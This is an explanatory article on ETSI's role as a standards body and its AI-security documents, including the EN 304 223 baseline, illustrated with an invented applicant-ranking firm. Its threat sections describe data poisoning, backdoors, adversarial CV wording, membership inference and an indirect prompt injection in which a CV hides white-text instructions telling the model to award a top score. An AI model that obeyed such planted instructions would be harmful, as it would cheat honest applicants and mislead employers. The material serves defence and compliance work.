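# ETSI and its standards for securing AI

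## What ETSI is and what its documents count for

ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit association that writes technical standards for telecommunications and information technology. EU law recognises it as one of three European standardisation organisations, alongside CEN, which covers most industries, and CENELEC, which covers electrical engineering. ETSI began work on protecting AI systems from attack in 2019 and published its first report on the subject in 2021. Many of its documents in this field are reports that explain a problem, some set requirements, and one, EN 304 223, is a full European Standard with baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI. The documents look much alike, so anyone who has to apply one, or judge whether a supplier did, first needs to know which kind it is.

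### The organisation

The European Conference of Postal and Telecommunications Administrations (CEPT) created ETSI in January 1988. The European Commission had suggested the idea in a Green Paper the year before, according to ETSI's *History*. ETSI is based in Sophia Antipolis, a technology park in the south of France, and is legally an association under the French law of 1 July 1901. It is therefore a private body, not an EU agency. Representatives of the Commission attend its General Assembly but cannot vote.

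ETSI had 938 member organisations from 64 countries at the end of 2024, and its *About us* now lists over 950. Companies, ministries, universities and research bodies join directly, whereas the members of CEN and CENELEC are national standards organisations. Larger members have more voting weight. Under ETSI's rulebook, the Directives (2026), a company with up to €135 million of communications-related turnover normally has a weight of 4, and one with more than €8 billion has a weight of 29.

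Luis Jorge Romero was director-general from 2011 to 2024, and during that time ETSI founded its AI security group and then made it permanent. In April 2024, the members elected Jan Ellsberger to succeed him (ETSI, 2024). Ellsberger had led standardisation at Ericsson for twelve years and had later worked at Huawei. Ellsberger's five-year term began on 1 July 2024, according to ETSI's magazine, *Enjoy* (2024).

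### What the letters before the number mean

The letters before an ETSI document's number show its type. TR 104 032, a Technical Report on tracing AI models, can only explain, while TS 104 050, a Technical Specification on an ontology of AI terms, can set requirements, even though both come from the same committee and number series. The title is a poor guide to a document's type, and so is the word "standard", which ETSI's *Standards making process* applies even to Technical Reports.

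The table draws on the Directives and on ETSI's *Understanding standards*. A Technical Committee (TC) is a permanent ETSI committee. An Industry Specification Group (ISG) is a temporary group for early work on a topic.

| Document | Who approves it | Requirements? | What follows in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Report (GR) | The ISG that wrote it | No | Nothing |
| Group Specification (GS) | The ISG that wrote it | Possibly; it may also just explain | Nothing by itself |
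| Technical Report (TR) | The TC that wrote it | No | Nothing |
| Special Report (SR) | Usually the TC that wrote it | No; it gives reference information | Nothing |
| Technical Specification (TS) | The TC that wrote it | Yes | Nothing by itself; a contract or a law can refer to it |
| ETSI Guide (EG) | The whole membership | No; it guides ETSI's own standards work | Nothing |
| ETSI Standard (ES) | The whole membership | Yes | As for a TS |
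| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies | Yes | It becomes a national standard, and conflicting national standards go |
| Harmonised standard (an EN that the Commission requested) | Only national standards bodies that EU law recognises | Yes | As for an EN, plus a presumption of conformity once its reference is in the Official Journal |

A Technical Specification and a European Standard can have the same text but different authority. The committee that drafts a specification also approves it, so its publication shows little more than that the organisations taking part in that committee agreed on the text. After approval, the committee has 14 days to submit the specification, and the Secretariat, ETSI's permanent staff, has 30 days to publish it.

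A European Standard takes longer, because the decision moves outside the committee:

1. At least four members propose the standard, and a Technical Committee drafts it and approves the draft.
2. The national standards bodies open the draft to public comment in their own countries, and each casts a national vote.
3. If technical comments come in, the committee works through them. When it makes minor changes, the national bodies vote again.
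4. The standard passes if at least 71% of the weighted votes are in favour.

Consumer, environmental, trade-union and small-business organisations are full members of ETSI, as ETSI told the Commission in its report for 2025. They can comment on a draft European Standard but cannot vote on it.

After publication, the national bodies have three months to announce the standard, then six more to make it a national standard and withdraw whatever conflicts with it. A successful vote commits the bodies of all EU and EFTA countries, including those that voted against. Other countries adopt the standard only if they voted for it.

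Even then nobody has to comply. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". A buyer gains a single text that has the same status in about thirty countries and that a contract can cite by number. The votes show that people agreed on the measures, but they don't test whether the measures stop attacks.

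### Standards that the Commission requests

EU product laws tend to set out "essential requirements" in broad terms and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission issues a standardisation request to ask named standardisation organisations to write standards in support of a particular law. The request sets a deadline and the requirements for the standards' content. Each organisation has one month to accept or refuse.

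A European Standard that answers such a request is a harmonised standard. The Commission and the standardisation organisations assess whether the text fulfils the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Anyone who follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, which is known as the presumption of conformity. ETSI has long produced harmonised standards for radio equipment, and a manufacturer that builds to the harmonised standards for the Radio Equipment Directive can rely on them when it puts the CE mark on a product.

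The word "harmonised" has two meanings here. Under the European Union's Regulation, a requested standard is harmonised as soon as the standardisation organisation adopts it. ETSI uses the word only for standards that the Commission has already cited in the Official Journal. Citation can come some time after adoption, and ETSI's *One year on* (2026) lists shorter citation delays among the institute's policy aims for the year. A supplier who offers a harmonised standard as proof of compliance should be able to give the Official Journal reference, because a standard carries no presumption of conformity until it is cited there.

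Companies may draft a standard that the Commission has requested, but they no longer decide on it. Since a 2022 amendment, only the national standards bodies may accept a request on ETSI's behalf, approve the work items for it and adopt the result. ActuIA reported that the Commission wanted to avoid "undue influence" by actors from other countries in areas such as cybersecurity. ETSI, where companies from five continents vote directly, needed new procedures and had them in its Directives by December 2023. The national bodies also vote when the Commission requests a Technical Specification or a report, though only a European Standard can become a harmonised standard.

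### From ISG SAI to TC SAI

ETSI's work on AI security began in an Industry Specification Group, which can publish only Group Reports and Group Specifications, among the lighter documents in the table. Four members can start such a group, and non-members can take part. It runs for up to two years at a time unless the director-general extends it.

ETSI set up such a group in 2019, the ISG on Securing Artificial Intelligence (ISG SAI). The founding members were BT, Telefónica, Huawei, the consultancy Cadzow Communications and the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Converge Digest listed three aims:

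- securing AI from attack, where AI is the component that needs defending;
- mitigating against AI, where an attacker uses AI to improve an attack;
- using AI to strengthen security against other threats.

The documents still divide along these aims, so it helps to check which one a document serves. A report on AI-generated fake voices, for example, serves the second and is of little use to someone who wants to protect a model. The group's first task was to write a problem statement that would rank the threats and so set the scope of later work. By ETSI's count, the group had published at least nine reports by 2023.

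In October 2023 ETSI turned the group into a Technical Committee, TC SAI, because the Directives bar an ISG from doing work that the Commission has requested. ETSI (2023) explained that a committee could contribute to such requests directly, and named the coming AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act on products with digital elements, and the NIS2 Directive on network security as possible subjects. The change made the group eligible for a request but did not result in one. The Commission had already addressed its draft request on AI to CEN and CENELEC.

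TC SAI elected Scott Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items at its first meeting, on 4 December 2023 (ETSI, 2023). ETSI's current leaflet on the committee still lists Cadzow as chair, with George Sharkov, Alec Brusilovsky and Li Tieyan as vice-chairs. The committee released 17 publications in its first two years, a much faster pace than the ISG's.

Part of that pace came from inherited documents. When a committee takes over an ISG document, it uses the full text as the draft of a new one, and the old version may stay online unchanged. Cadzow (2024), in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, listed the problem statement, the report on mitigation strategies and the report on data supply chains among the inherited items. The same study can therefore exist as both a Group Report and a later Technical Report, and the later version is normally the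 one to use. Neither type of report contains requirements. The ontology changed status as well as number, from a report to a Technical Specification.

The committee has added a fourth area, the societal security and safety of AI, to its original three, according to ETSI's *TC SAI*. It leaves out ethics because of what ETSI expects of a requirement, as Cadzow explains. A requirement must be unambiguous, complete and testable, among other things, so that there is a clear way to show that an implementation complies. Cadzow thought it unlikely that anyone could write an ethics requirement that meets these criteria. The same criteria are worth applying to the committee's security requirements.

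### ETSI's other work on AI

Two ISGs work on using AI to run networks. ZSM (Zero-touch network and Service Management), which dates from 2018, works towards networks that operate without manual intervention. ENI (Experiential Networked Intelligence) works on systems that learn from a network's behaviour and help operators manage it. ENI was still active in December 2025, when it replied to a group at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, about plans for AI-native networks. A newer committee, TC NET, will work on some of the same topics with the powers of a permanent committee. ETSI (2026) included autonomous network operations and AI agents in its remit and scheduled its first meeting for October 2026.

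A group called OCG AI coordinates these efforts. Its chair, Markus Mueck, also chairs ETSI's Board. In *ETSI Activities in Artificial Intelligence and Data*, Mueck names TC SAI and the data committee, TC DATA, as the two main committees for AI and data work. TC MTS handles testing and supplies methods and specification languages to the other committees, according to OpenSSF's *ETSI Overview*. TC SAI planned its report on the security testing of AI as joint work with TC MTS.

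ETSI also runs conferences, including one on AI in February 2024. 3GPP's *ETSI AI and Data Conference* (2025) announced another for 9–11 February 2026 at Sophia Antipolis. ETSI has also held a series of conferences on cybersecurity standards with CEN, CENELEC and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. Slides from these events are often the clearest account of what a committee intends, but they have no standing as ETSI documents.

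ETSI has its widest reach through the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which it co-founded in 1998. In 3GPP, standards bodies from several regions jointly write the specifications for mobile networks. Machine learning already has uses in 5G-Advanced, the later stage of 5G. Gabrysch (2026) lists energy saving as one of them. For example, a model can forecast traffic so that the network can put radio cells to sleep when few people need them. Gabrysch classes this as AI added on top of an existing network. The design of 6G is still undecided. In *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, Tomás (2026) reported in October that 3GPP was studying three options for the core network: AI inside the existing network functions, a separate AI domain, or an architecture built more around agents.

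ETSI is exploring whether the 3GPP model would suit AI. In 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Japan's Telecommunication Technology Committee (TTC) and South Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) to look into a global partnership for AI specifications, according to Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers*. ETSI has worked with TTC since 1999 and made a partnership agreement with TTA in 2025. The letter covers only preliminary activities, so neither the global partnership nor its specifications exist yet. In 3GPP, the partners agree on one text and each publishes it as its own, with ETSI normally publishing it as a Technical Specification. AI specifications made the same way could appear in Europe, Japan and Korea at about the same time. In Europe they would have the same legal weight as any other Technical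 Specification, which is adopted without a national vote and gives no presumption of conformity.

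## Finding the threats to an AI system and choosing defences

A security team can use ETSI's AI reports in the order it works: describe the problem, identify the threats, check the data, choose defences, test them and document the system. The table pairs each current document with its predecessor, following the catalogue in TR 104 065, where ETSI (2025) compared its documents with the AI Act.

| Task | Current document | What it replaced |
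|---|---|---|
| Describe the problem | TR 104 221 (January 2025) | GR SAI 004 (2020) |
| Name the threats | TS 104 050 (March 2025) | GR SAI 001 (2022) |
| Check where data came from | TR 104 048 (January 2025) | GR SAI 002 (2021) |
| Choose defences | TR 104 222, version 1.2.1 (July 2024) | GR SAI 005 (2021) |
| Test | TR 104 066 (July 2024) | Work item SAI 003; the catalogue lists no published report |
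| Document the system | TS 104 224 (March 2025) | GR SAI 007 (2023) |

### A firm that ranks job applicants

The threats are easier to follow in a single system. Larkfield, an invented firm, sells employers a tool for ranking job applicants. It downloaded an open-weight language model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and trained it further on old applications and the decisions recruiters had made about them. An applicant uploads a CV, a program extracts the text, and the model returns a score and a short explanation. The employer's recruiters then see the applicants in order of score. When they move someone up or down, Larkfield keeps the correction for the next round of training.

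### Describing the problem and naming the threats

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (TR 104 221, 2025) divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages, from acquiring data to updating the finished model. It sorts the threats at each stage by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Acquiring data raises only integrity problems, whereas training and deployment can raise all three kinds. The stage-by-stage analysis leaves out weaknesses common to all software, so a threat list based on it alone would omit stolen passwords and unpatched servers. TR 104 030, which applies a general set of security controls to the AI sector, covers more of these weaknesses.

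The report also grades attackers by how much they know about the system, from zero knowledge, where they see only inputs and outputs, to full knowledge, where they also understand the internal design. Anyone can download Larkfield's base model, so even an outsider has partial knowledge and can practise attacks on their own copy.

The team takes its vocabulary from ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), or TS 104 050. In this document, a threat consists of an asset, a threat agent and the agent's harmful action on the asset. Attacks on a model fall into three classes, depending on whether the attacker wants the model to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing. The document also lists the people involved: data owners, system or model providers, training data providers, consumers, and outsiders who can influence the inputs. One person can hold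 several roles. Larkfield's applicants, for example, are outsiders who also provide training data, since this year's CVs may be used to train next year's model.

TS 104 050 is a Technical Specification, but it contains few requirements (statements using "shall"), and those concern how to model a threat. A buyer therefore learns very little about how a system is protected from a supplier's claim to comply with it.

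### Data poisoning

In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or wrongly labelled examples in the data that a model learns from. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs fit the examples, including the attacker's. At Larkfield, a dishonest recruiter could keep promoting graduates of one training school so that the next version of the model favours that school.

A backdoor is a narrower attack in which the attacker teaches the model to react to a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary accuracy tests will usually miss the backdoor. Larkfield could also inherit a backdoor from the model it downloaded. ETSI warns that further training on local data does not necessarily remove poison from a pre-trained model, and that undoing the damage takes a lot of retraining with reliable data.

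There is good reason to check where training data came from before choosing defences. According to ETSI's catalogue, TR 104 048 covers how developers obtain training data, the rules and protocols for handling it, and the gaps in standards for its traceability and integrity.

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (2024), TR 104 222, covers the defences. It separates "model enhancement" mitigations, which modify the model, from "model-agnostic" ones, which do not. Larkfield can use both kinds, but a company that only rents access to someone else's model is mostly limited to the second. One sentence in the report seems to reverse the two. It gives model enhancement as the only option when nobody can update a deployed model, which contradicts the report's own definition.

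TR 104 222 keeps the headings of its predecessor from 2021, which gives the costs and limits of each defence. Against poisoning, ETSI (2021) recommends collecting data in a controlled environment, though this can be infeasible where attackers are active. Other methods search for bad examples:

- Reject on negative impact (RONI) trains the model with and without each data point and drops the points that make it worse. The repeated training is slow even for small models and hopeless for a large language model.
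- A cheaper variant tests whole groups of data from the same source. Larkfield could group corrections by employer, provided its records of who made them are right.
- Gradient shaping limits how strongly unusual examples can pull on the model during training. It adds almost no computing time, but it does not stop strong attacks.

Fine-pruning defends against backdoors by removing the less important neurons and retraining the rest, with some loss of accuracy. Other methods look for the trigger and depend on an assumption about it. Neural Cleanse, for example, relies on the trigger being unusually small and fails when triggers vary in size.

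ETSI considers ordinary poisoning easy to detect through testing if the inputs are stable and the test set is large and representative. It suggests measuring performance for each class separately, because an overall average can hide damage to one class.

### Measuring the quality of data

In 2026 ETSI's data committee, TC DATA, published TR 104 180, which defines 18 metrics for data quality, with a formula for each. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) describes four groups of metrics. The first covers basics such as completeness, accuracy and duplicates, and the second whether the data is available, documented and up to date. The other two cover fairness and privacy.

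The researchers tried the metrics on two public datasets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines did well because they were complete, accurate and steady over time. A US census dataset, built to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, did worse. About 31% of the men in it were high earners, against about 11% of the women, and TR 104 180 treats a gap that large as a warning sign for bias. Age, race, sex and country together were enough to single out some individuals. The dataset also held unmasked, unencrypted personal information.

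The gender gap is harder to interpret than the privacy failures. It could come from a skewed sample or be an accurate record of unequal pay. A model trained on the data would learn the inequality in either case. Larkfield's archive of past hiring decisions has the same problem.

The working group also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset against the metrics. A good score does not rule out poisoning, because a careful attacker's records can be complete, consistent and recent. ETSI had similarly criticised an earlier method for estimating data quality for dealing mostly with innocent errors and not addressing targeted attacks.

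### Evasion by crafted inputs

An evasion attack changes a model's input rather than the model itself. Suppose a model *f* gives the label *f*(*x*) to an input *x*. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that *f*(*x* + *d*) differs from *f*(*x*), while keeping the size of *d* below some limit *r* so that a person would not notice it. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate which direction of change raises the model's error fastest, then move the input in that direction in small steps. Altering a few pixels can be enough to make a system misclassify an image. An attacker without the parameters can work on a similar model, because examples that fool one model often fool another.

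Attacks on text change words rather than pixels. An applicant could swap synonyms into a CV and test each version on Larkfield's public base model until the score rises, and the CV would still read naturally.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. ETSI reports fairly good results when the developer uses a strong method to generate the examples. Training takes longer, by a factor that depends on how robust the developer wants the model to be, and the protection may still be too weak for some applications.

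Certified robustness goes further by requiring a proof that no attack can succeed by changing a given input by less than *r*. Exact proofs are feasible only for small networks. Approximate methods can handle larger ones, but they may reject a robust model. Either way, the proof covers only changes smaller than *r*, and an applicant who rewrites half a CV makes a much larger change.

Several less demanding defences failed once attackers adapted to them. Researchers found ways around JPEG compression, which was meant to remove small changes to images, and around methods that hide which changes to an input would increase the model's error. ETSI still thinks a breakable defence can be good enough for some uses, because adapting an attack takes more effort, which makes such attacks less likely.

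### Model inversion and membership inference

In both attacks, the attacker uses a model's answers to learn about its training data. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker can submit the record and look for unusually high confidence. At Larkfield, a positive result could reveal that a named person had once applied for a job through the firm.

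In a model inversion attack, the attacker chooses an output and keeps adjusting an input until the model gives that output with high confidence. The final input may resemble real training data. ETSI's TR 104 221 defines model inversion as finding the input behind a prediction, while its TS 104 050 defines it as reconstructing training examples. A threat list should state which definition it uses.

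The simplest defences are to limit the number of queries and to reveal less in each answer. Larkfield could show recruiters the ranking without exact scores, but recruiters would then be unable to tell a narrow lead from a wide one. A filter that evens out the model's confidence scores can weaken both attacks with little loss of accuracy, but the developer needs part of the training data to build it.

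Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any single record can influence the finished model. The developer adds random noise to each training update, so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any training result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise. According to ETSI, differential privacy significantly reduces accuracy when large models learn from complex data.

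ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence TC (SAI); Privacy aspects of AI/ML systems* (2024), TR 104 225, covers privacy more broadly. It also covers homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, and separates preventive measures from responses to an attack.

### Indirect prompt injection

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it has to process as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the document and waits for the system to read it.

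An applicant to Larkfield could add a line to their CV, in tiny white type, instructing the model to ignore the criteria and give them the top score. A recruiter who opens the file would see a normal CV, but the extraction program would pass the line to the model. The applicant needs little technical skill and no access to the model's parameters.

In the terms of TS 104 050, the attacker wants to make the model do the wrong thing, or reveal confidential information if the hidden text asks for it. But neither the clauses of TS 104 050 nor TR 104 221 name the attack, and the table of defences in TR 104 222 has no row for it. Defences against evasion are a poor substitute because many of them are designed for small changes to a genuine input, whereas an injected instruction can be several sentences long.

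Larkfield therefore has to work out its own defence. It can compare the extracted text with the visible page and flag any CV where they differ, although this misses instructions in visible type. It can label the CV in the prompt as material rather than instructions, although the model may still follow instructions in it. Limiting the damage is more dependable. If the model scores each CV separately and has no access to email or other files, a hidden line can affect only one applicant's score. A person can then check surprising results, although this takes up some of the time the employer bought the tool to save. The risk would grow if Larkfield turned the model into an agent that books interviews or writes to applicants, because hidden text could then trigger those actions too.

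The age of the reports explains much of the gap. ETSI published the original problem statement, mitigation report, data report, threat ontology and hardware report between December 2020 and March 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and well before language-model agents were common. Revision did not close the gap in the three core documents:

- TR 104 221 refers to the AI Act and to impersonation with generative AI, but the newest dated case among its real-world examples is from 2020.
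- TR 104 222 cites nothing newer than 2021.
- TS 104 050 confines itself to "weak AI", software for specific, predefined tasks. That is a poor description of a model that may follow any instruction it reads.

TR 104 031, from January 2024, uses "AI agents" to mean distributed systems that exchange models or learned knowledge. For prompt injection, a team has to consult the baseline standard, EN 304 223, instead. It explicitly addresses indirect prompt injection, according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, a summary from a software-architecture project. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), TR 104 128, gives examples of how to meet the baseline's provisions.

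### Larkfield's threat list

Hidden instructions come first on the list because any applicant can try them. The order of the rest is a matter of judgement, and another firm with the same system might reasonably order them differently.

| Threat | How it reaches Larkfield | Defence | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV with hidden instructions | Any applicant | Compare extracted and visible text; score CVs separately; have a person check odd results | Visible instructions get past the comparison; checking takes time |
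| Poisoned corrections | A recruiter who favours certain applicants | Test corrections in groups before retraining | Needs reliable records of who made them |
| Wording tuned to the model | An applicant who practises on the public base model | Adversarial training | Longer training and limited protection |
| Backdoor in the base model | The original developer, or a tampered copy | Check the download's origin; search for triggers; retrain on clean data | Detectors depend on assumptions about the trigger |
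| Exposure of past applicants | A customer who sends many queries | Hide exact scores; limit queries; use differential privacy | Less useful results and lower accuracy |
| Theft of the adapted model | A break-in, or a customer who copies its behaviour through queries | Encrypt the parameters; limit queries; add a watermark | A watermark can help prove ownership but does not prevent copying |

### Testing and documenting

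ETSI's TR 104 066 covers several techniques for security testing. Metamorphic testing suits Larkfield well because nobody knows the correct score for a CV. The tester changes something that should not matter, such as the applicant's name, and checks that the score stays the same. In differential testing, the tester gives two models the same inputs and examines the cases where they disagree. Coverage-guided fuzzing alters inputs automatically and keeps the variants that exercise untested parts of the system. TR 104 066 also covers criteria for deciding when a team has tested enough.

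The report covers the machine-learning component but not testing how that component works with the rest of the system, according to KIOS's *certification and evaluation*, a list of standards from a research centre at the University of Cyprus. This is a serious limit for Larkfield, because the hidden-text attack depends on the program that extracts text from the file. The firm should therefore test with complete CV files, uploaded through the page that applicants use.

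The team then uses TS 104 224 to document what the system is for, where its data comes from and who is liable for it. For Larkfield, the purpose might be to rank applicants for a recruiter to review. An employer who automatically rejected everyone below a certain score would be using the tool outside its stated purpose, and the record would make that easy to show. The specification also covers explaining decisions, both from the system's design and after they are made. Larkfield should not count the model's own written explanations as proof, since they may not reflect how it reached a score.

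### Documents for narrower problems

TR 104 032, on traceability, covers ways to verify a model's origin and integrity and to protect its creator's ownership. Larkfield needs the verification methods when it downloads the base model and the ownership protections if someone copies its adapted version.

Two older Group Reports cover the hardware and platforms that AI systems run on. GR SAI 006 (2022) covers hardware as a source of both protection and new weaknesses. GR SAI 009 (2023) sets out a framework for protecting models and data on a computing platform, in storage and in use. ETSI now also lists a document with security requirements for such platforms. In TR 104 221, ETSI warns that a trusted execution environment, an isolated area for sensitive computation, may not match the performance of ordinary processors or graphics chips.

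TR 104 062, the successor to GR SAI 011, covers manipulated voices, faces and text, and the limits of the measures against them. ETSI cites a case in which fraudsters imitated a voice and persuaded an energy company's employee to transfer $240,000. Someone could use the same technique against Larkfield's customers in a remote interview, and securing the ranking model would not protect them.

A firm that wants to try out a defence with partners can use TR 104 067, which replaced GR SAI 013 and offers a lightweight framework for joint proofs of concept.

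ETSI has a format for reporting attacks that succeed despite these defences, called the AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE). ETSI lists two parts, a global framework and a common container. If Larkfield and its competitors all described hidden-text CVs in this format, they could recognise a trick used against several of them sooner than they would from free-text reports.

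## Applying the AI security baseline and checking that it is met

Once Larkfield has chosen its defences, its customers will want assurance that the defences are adequate. Larkfield and its customers can both work from the list of 72 numbered provisions in EN 304 223. The list began as guidance from the British government.

### From a British code to a European Standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a draft of its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* from 15 May to 9 August 2024. The code builds on guidelines that the NCSC published in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. According to NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, 80% of the 123 responses supported the approach and 11% opposed it. DSIT reported that many respondents wanted more help with implementation and that some doubted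 the market had enough people with the right skills.

DSIT added a principle on disposing of data and models and commissioned the security architect John Sotiropoulos to write an implementation guide. DSIT published its voluntary *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January and planned to submit it and the guide to ETSI. ETSI published the Code as TS 104 223 in April and the guide as TR 104 128 in May.

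National standards bodies then voted on the specification from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted it as a European Standard the day voting closed. The national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it, but some did so much earlier. EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body, lists its edition as valid from 31 December 2025, and iTeh Standards (2026) dates Slovenia's edition to January 2026.

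DSIT had promised to bring its own Code into line with ETSI's text. In January 2026, the trade association techUK expected this to happen soon (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*), but DSIT's page for the Code still listed no update in May. ETSI's own wording has also changed between versions. For example, the specification required firms to update their security training "where necessary", and the European Standard drops those two words. A supplier who claims to follow "the Code" or "the ETSI baseline" should therefore give a document number and version.

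### Scope, roles and provisions

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the full text of EN 304 223, covers AI systems intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build and test purely for research. It addresses security, not fairness, so a tool that meets every provision could still rank applicants unfairly.

Most duties fall on three roles, and Larkfield holds all of them. It is a Developer because it adapts a model, a System Operator because it runs the tool for employers, and a Data Custodian because it decides how old applications and corrections may be used. Many provisions require one role to inform or support another. At Larkfield the same few people would fill both roles, so these provisions would be much less useful as a check.

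The recruiters are End-users, but the applicants don't clearly fit any of ETSI's categories. ETSI defines Affected Entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their outputs, but an applicant whom the model ranks last is directly affected. This looks like a drafting mistake, but it matters because Provision 5.3.1-1 requires a System Operator to explain to End-users how it will use their data, and nothing clearly extends that duty to applicants whose CVs end up in the training data. Data protection law may require an explanation anyway, and Larkfield would be wise to give one.

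The provisions come under 13 principles in five phases. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 31 | 22 | 9 |
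| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor behaviour | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Four provisions (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) contain both "shall" and "should". The table counts them as requirements because the main duty in each uses "shall". For example, 5.1.2-7 requires Larkfield to investigate an external provider before working with it, but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard.

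Under ETSI's guide, TR 104 128, organisations should follow each recommendation unless it is inappropriate, for instance because of the type of model. So an assessor can reasonably ask Larkfield to explain each one it skipped.

Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. A System Operator must keep logs under 5.4.2-1, but the baseline only recommends analysing them. It also only recommends treating a major update as a new version that needs fresh security testing. Larkfield retrains its model on recruiters' corrections, so it should probably treat both recommendations as requirements.

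### Eight provisions at Larkfield

The guide has an entry for every provision, with examples from four settings: a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud-detection system, a large language model offered to other developers, and an open-access language model. It predates the European Standard, but the two use the same provision numbers.

Larkfield most resembles the fraud-detection company, which also takes an open model and trains it further. But that company's model processes only transactions, so its staff training focuses on attacks such as poisoning and model theft. Larkfield should add material from the chatbot example, which uses a list from OWASP, a software-security foundation, of the ten main risks for language-model applications. The examples are not mandatory, and a firm can meet a provision in other ways.

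| Provision | What Larkfield does | Evidence it keeps | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-6 (shall): restrict the system's permissions | Gives the model one CV at a time and no access to email or other files | Access settings and the risk assessment behind them | A test CV gets the model to fetch another applicant's file |
| 5.1.3-2 (shall): pass on threats that the Developer cannot resolve | Warns recruiters that instructions inside a CV may raise its score | The dated warning and a list of recipients | Recruiters trust a suspicious top score because nobody warned them |
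| 5.1.4-3 (shall): support human oversight with technical measures where it is a risk control | Holds back the score of any CV whose extracted and visible text differ until a person has looked at it | Records of each alert and decision | Recruiters approve planted test CVs without opening them |
| 5.2.1-4.1 (shall): check data and inputs, and repeat this when feedback changes the model | Tests corrections in groups before retraining | Test results and rejected corrections for each version | One employer's corrections change scores for other employers |
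| 5.2.3-3 (shall): re-run evaluations on released models | Repeats the publisher's tests on the base model and adds its own | Test files, results and the exact model version | There are no results for the version in use, or they differ widely from the publisher's |
| 5.2.4-1.2 (shall): release hashes for model components given to others | Publishes a hash for every model file it sends to a customer | Hashes and release dates | The customer's copy produces a different hash |
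| 5.2.4-2.1 (should): record the source and time of training data | Records the web address and download time of any public job adverts it trains on | The record, stored with the dataset | Someone reports a poisoned website, and Larkfield cannot tell whether it used it |
| 5.4.2-1 (shall): log system and user actions | Logs uploads, model versions, scores and recruiters' changes | The logs, with restricted access | Larkfield cannot reconstruct how an applicant got a score |

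Larkfield can test the limits on the model's permissions cheaply by submitting a few planted CVs.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. If the hash of Larkfield's base model matches the published one, Larkfield has the file that the original developer released. The match does not show whether that file already contained a backdoor when it was released. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 applies only to whoever releases the file. Larkfield must check its download under provision 5.2.1-2, which requires processes for authenticating assets.

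Provision 5.2.3-3 does not specify which evaluations to run, so a firm could satisfy its wording by repeating an accuracy test, which would usually miss a backdoor. The guide's references include TextAttack, a program that generates adversarial examples for language models. Larkfield could use it to look for synonym swaps that raise a CV's score.

Provision 5.1.4-3 creates an odd incentive to leave human checks out of a risk plan. Larkfield relies on people to check surprising results, so human oversight is one of its risk controls and the firm must support that oversight with technical measures. If Larkfield left these checks out of its plan, it would face only recommendations on oversight.

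### What the text leaves open

EN 304 223 sets no numerical thresholds. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to make sure that systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks, but ETSI does not specify which attacks or how often the defence has to work. Larkfield could not conform on a strict reading, since no defence reliably stops its model from following instructions in a CV, but almost any firm that had made an effort could conform on a loose one. Provision 5.2.5-1 requires security testing before release but sets no required result.

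Cost can also justify a weaker defence. Under 5.1.3-1.3, System Operators weigh several considerations when choosing controls, including "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". If Larkfield pays for a check on hidden text and a competitor decides it costs too much, both could claim to have followed the provision. The competitor sets its own risk tolerance, even though honest applicants bear much of the risk when someone else cheats.

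The baseline also requires little on human oversight. Four of the five provisions under principle 4 are recommendations, including the one on building in the capability for oversight.

Some provisions are unambiguous and testable, as Cadzow expects of a requirement. For example, anyone can check whether a firm has published a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, as provision 5.2.2-4 requires. The duty to "withstand" attacks is far more ambiguous and harder to test.

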